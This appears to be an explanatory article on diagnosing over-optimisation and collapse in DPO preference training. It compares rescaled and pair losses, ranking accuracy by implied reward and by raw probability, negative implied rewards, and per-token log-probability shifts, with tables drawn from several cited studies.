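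One reason may be that the loss hardly responds to the most extreme pairs. At β = 0.01, a pair with a margin of 500 nats adds only 0.007 to the summed loss, so doubling its margin barely changes the average loss. Margins this large occurred in the HelpSteer3 sweep at β = 0.0025, where the median was 87 nats and the mean 152, but one pair in twenty had a margin above about 700.

### Better measures of distance

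Kruzhilov's first alternative is the rescaled DPO loss:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}{2}$$

After rescaling, the training loss starts at zero for every β, and two runs with the same βΔ get different values. But the worse model can have the lower loss. In a three-pass comparison on UltraFeedback, the rescaled loss ended at −17.5 for β = 0.01 and −9.0 for β = 0.02. After six passes with the same settings, the model trained at β = 0.01 scored 49.4% on AlpacaEval 2, while the model trained at β = 0.02 scored 63.4%.

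The second alternative leaves out both β and the reference model:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

This pair loss is comparable across β, and on a given set of pairs it falls as the margins grow. These are some of its values from the HelpSteer3 sweep:

| β | Pair loss | KL per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 13.93 | 0.04 |
| 0.0015 | 11.45 | 0.61 |
| 0.003 | 9.91 | 0.99 |
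| 0.01 | 11.55 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 13.23 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 13.80 | 0.01 |

The model that moved furthest from the reference has the lowest pair loss, so a developer who chose the run with the lowest loss would choose the most changed model, which is risky when the aim is to avoid collapse. Both alternatives help measure how far a run has moved, but neither identifies the distance at which collapse becomes likely.

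### Ranking accuracy by implied reward

There are two ways to determine which answer in a pair a DPO model ranks higher. One compares the answers' implied DPO rewards, so the model ranks the pair correctly whenever the preference margin is positive. The other compares the answers' raw probabilities under the trained model, without using the reference model.

Liu and colleagues measured both on UltraFeedback's validation pairs. Bold marks the β at which each model did best on AlpacaEval 2.

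| β | Mistral-7B, implied reward | Mistral-7B, raw probability | Tulu-2-7B, implied reward | Tulu-2-7B, raw probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (before DPO) | 50.0% | 43.5% | 50.0% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 77.3% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 77.8% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | **76.6%** | **53.6%** |
| 0.01 | **75.1%** | **60.5%** | 75.8% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

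Mistral's ranking accuracy by implied reward was highest at β = 0.005, where its quality had already dropped. At the same β, Tulu-2 produced degenerate text but still ranked 75.0% of pairs correctly, only 2.8 percentage points below its highest accuracy.

Tulu-2's ranking accuracy began to fall before its quality did. But the drop between β = 0.05 and β = 0.02 was only 1.2 points, and each accuracy has a standard error of roughly 1 point on a validation set of about 2,000 pairs. Mistral's accuracy rose throughout, so watching for a fall in accuracy would have given no warning.

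*Ultra-DPO* (2026) later found the same mismatch. As a DPO model moved further from its reference model, measured by KL divergence, its accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs kept improving, but its win rate against the reference peaked and then declined. With reinforcement learning against a reward model, reward and win rate rose together over the range tested.

Accuracy on the training pairs has a similar weakness. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* found that this accuracy helped rank hyperparameter settings for the two smallest Qwen3 models, but not consistently for larger ones.

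Very low ranking accuracy can still be a bad sign. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* compares six losses on each of three models. Calculated from its published figures, the rank correlation between accuracy on UltraFeedback and AlpacaEval 2 score is about 0.8 for each model. In the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with DPO plus an SFT term ranked only 37.7% of pairs correctly, and its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 18.8% to 4.1%. Li and colleagues instead found a negative correlation between ranking accuracy and an outside judge's scores, so the relationship depends on which losses are compared.

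### Could raw probability serve as a signal?

Accuracy by raw probability looks more promising because it climbs steadily towards collapse in both of the models that Liu and colleagues tested. The reason follows from the definition of the margin:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\Delta$$

If the reference model gives the worse answer a log-probability 40 nats higher than the better one, training must shift the difference by more than 40 nats to reverse the order. In the invented example, run A ranks the pair correctly by implied reward but not by raw probability, while run B ranks it correctly by both. Such deficits are common, partly because longer answers tend to be less probable, regardless of quality.

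Raw accuracy therefore reflects how often training has reversed the reference model's rankings. This makes it another measure of distance from that model, with a convenient scale of 0 to 100%.

In hindsight, a cut-off of 55% would have worked well here. Choosing the smallest β that stays below the cut-off gives 0.02 for both models. This is Tulu-2's best setting, and Mistral's score there was only 0.2 points below its best.

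The cut-off is conservative but imprecise, because no single raw accuracy separates good models from broken ones. At β = 0.01 both models had a raw accuracy of 60.5%, but Mistral was at its best while Tulu-2 had fallen below its starting score. At β = 0.005 Mistral reached 70.4% and still wrote far better answers than before DPO, while Tulu-2 was degenerate at 68.0%.

The cut-off also changes with the loss. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral with a version of DPO that has no reference model. Their best run had a raw accuracy of 69.7% and scored 12.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 7.6% for the starting model. A different dataset would probably move the cut-off too, since the reference model might rank far more of the pairs correctly at the start.

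The agreement could easily be luck, because there are only two models and the 55% rule was chosen after their scores were known. A fair test would fix the rule in advance and apply it to new models trained on the same pairs.

### When the better answer becomes less likely

Ranking measures compare two answers, so they don't detect when both become less probable. A simple additional check is whether the better answer's implied reward is negative, which means the answer is less probable than it was under the reference model.

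*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) found this check more informative than the margin or ranking accuracy for choosing checkpoints. The study tested 16 combinations of β, learning rate and training length on agents that handle customer requests by calling software tools. One combination improved the agent on airline, retail and banking tasks. Another collapsed to a score of 0.01 on banking, and a third lost much of its ability on airline and retail tasks.

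Zero is a natural cut-off for the reward and needs no tuning. In ordinary chat, though, a negative reward would raise many false alarms. Shi and colleagues found that chat win rates often improved while the better answers became somewhat less likely. This may be because a chat model can move probability from one good wording to another, whereas a request to change a flight may have only one correct tool call.

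### Changes in single tokens

The third measurement looks inside the answers. For each token, it takes the log of the probability under the trained model divided by the probability under the reference:

$$d_t=\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}$$

Token extremity is a count of how many values are very large, around 10 nats in either direction.

The DPO loss uses only the change in each whole answer's log-probability, which is the sum of $d_t$ over its tokens. A 200-token answer can lose 20 nats because every token became about 10% less likely, or because one token became 485 million times less likely and the rest stayed the same. The loss is the same in both cases. Liu and colleagues conclude that constraining whole answers doesn't effectively prevent extreme changes to single tokens.

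To see how β affects these changes, they averaged $d_t$ for each vocabulary token over the UltraFeedback validation set, using the Mistral models from their sweep. DPO made most tokens somewhat less likely and changed a small group of tokens far more than the rest. That group grew as β fell.

The end-of-sequence token, which a model produces to finish its answer, had the largest average drop of any token that occurred at least 100 times. The drop was larger at smaller β, and answers generally became longer. At β = 0.01 they averaged 359 tokens, compared with 205 before training.

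Lowering the probability of the end-of-sequence token alone can make answers much longer. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of stopping at each point where an answer could reasonably end, so that on average it stops at the second such point. If the token's log-probability falls by 2 nats, the chance drops to about 7%, and the model passes about 14 stopping points on average before it ends. With a fall of 10 nats, it would almost always run to the length limit.

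Long answers can still be an improvement, however. The version of DPO without a reference model generally gave the end-of-sequence token more extreme probabilities than DPO did. Its best run averaged 745 tokens per answer, and these answers were wordy but scored above the starting model's. DPO models showed a clearer difference between the token's probability after better answers and after worse ones, so that difference may be more informative than the probability itself.

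Liu and colleagues suggest that extreme token changes partly explain why DPO is so sensitive to β. Their evidence can't show that these changes come before a collapse, because they measured them only in Mistral, which never became degenerate in the sweep. The changes were also already growing while Mistral's scores improved.

### Large changes in improved models

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* provides the numbers needed to test a cut-off. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities rose or fell by less than 2.5 nats. But the largest drop in an answer was typically about 10 nats.

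The paper also reports outliers for two other models, counting only tokens whose log-probability fell by at least 2 nats. In Mistral-7B-Instruct trained with DPO, 4.9% of tokens are outliers, and they account for about 68% of the total fall in log-probability. In OLMo-7B, 1.8% of tokens account for a similar share. Most tokens hardly change, which helps explain how a model can improve while its training answers become less likely.

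The changes are so uneven partly because of the softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. If a token has probability $p$, raising its raw score by a small amount raises its log-probability by $1-p$ times that amount. The same increase in raw score therefore barely changes the log-probability of a token at 99%, but changes that of a token at 1% about 100 times as much. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* finds that low-probability tokens dominate the gradient.

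The affected tokens are mostly ordinary. In Mistral, the most common outliers were full stops, line breaks, "the" and commas. In OLMo, line breaks made up about a fifth of the outliers, and the end-of-text marker made up nearly 4%. These tokens are quite unlike the rare ones, such as "textt", that came to dominate in the models Li and colleagues studied.

If extreme changes were a sign of damage, models with larger changes should do worse. The next table compares DPO and SimPO with N-DPO and N-SimPO, variants that hold the two answers' combined probability near its starting value. Before training, Mistral scored 18.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and OLMo scored 4.5%.

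| Model and loss | Average change per token (nats) | Average among outliers (nats) | Largest drop (nats) | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, DPO | −0.30 | −4.1 | 22.6 | 23.7% |
| Mistral, N-DPO | −0.48 | −6.0 | 40.3 | 25.5% |
| Mistral, N-SimPO | −0.81 | −8.6 | 32.0 | 26.1% |
| Mistral, SimPO | −0.93 | −9.5 | 31.5 | 26.3% |
| OLMo, DPO | −0.16 | −5.9 | 57.4 | 9.0% |
| OLMo, N-DPO | −0.38 | −4.5 | 27.9 | 9.9% |
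| OLMo, N-SimPO | −0.06 | −3.2 | 9.7 | 8.7% |
| OLMo, SimPO | −0.06 | −4.1 | 15.1 | 5.2% |

For Mistral, the larger a model's average outlier, the higher its score. A rule that stopped training once any token had lost 30 nats would have rejected the three best Mistral models. But for OLMo, N-DPO had much smaller extremes than DPO and scored slightly higher, so larger outliers don't always accompany higher scores.

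A model with mild outliers can still do much worse on benchmarks. OLMo trained with N-SimPO had the mildest outliers in the table, but it lost an average of 4.8 points on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, the most of the eight models. It lost 14 points on one set of easy science questions.

The share of outliers, as the paper reports it, would also be a poor warning sign. The cut-off for an outlier was 2 nats for some models and higher for others, apparently to keep outliers at or below 5% of tokens. Three of the Mistral models have almost exactly 5% outliers, with cut-offs from 3.3 to 6.2 nats. To compare runs, a developer would need to use the same cut-off and the same answers for all of them.

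### Answers the model did not write

Another drawback of held-out pairs is that their answers usually come from other models or from people, so at every position the trained model only has to continue text that already makes sense. When it writes its own answer, each mistake becomes part of the text it continues from.

Held-out answers almost never contain loops like "the bread in the bread in the bread", so the probability that a model stuck in one adds another "bread" doesn't affect validation loss or ranking accuracy. The token measurements cover only tokens that occur in the held-out answers. A token like "textt" could therefore gain most of the probability and appear in the results only as lower probabilities for the tokens it displaced.

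Measuring $d_t$ on the model's own samples would close much of this gap. The average over those samples estimates the KL divergence per token, and a formerly rare token that now dominates the samples would have a very large positive $d_t$. This requires generating text but still doesn't require a judge.
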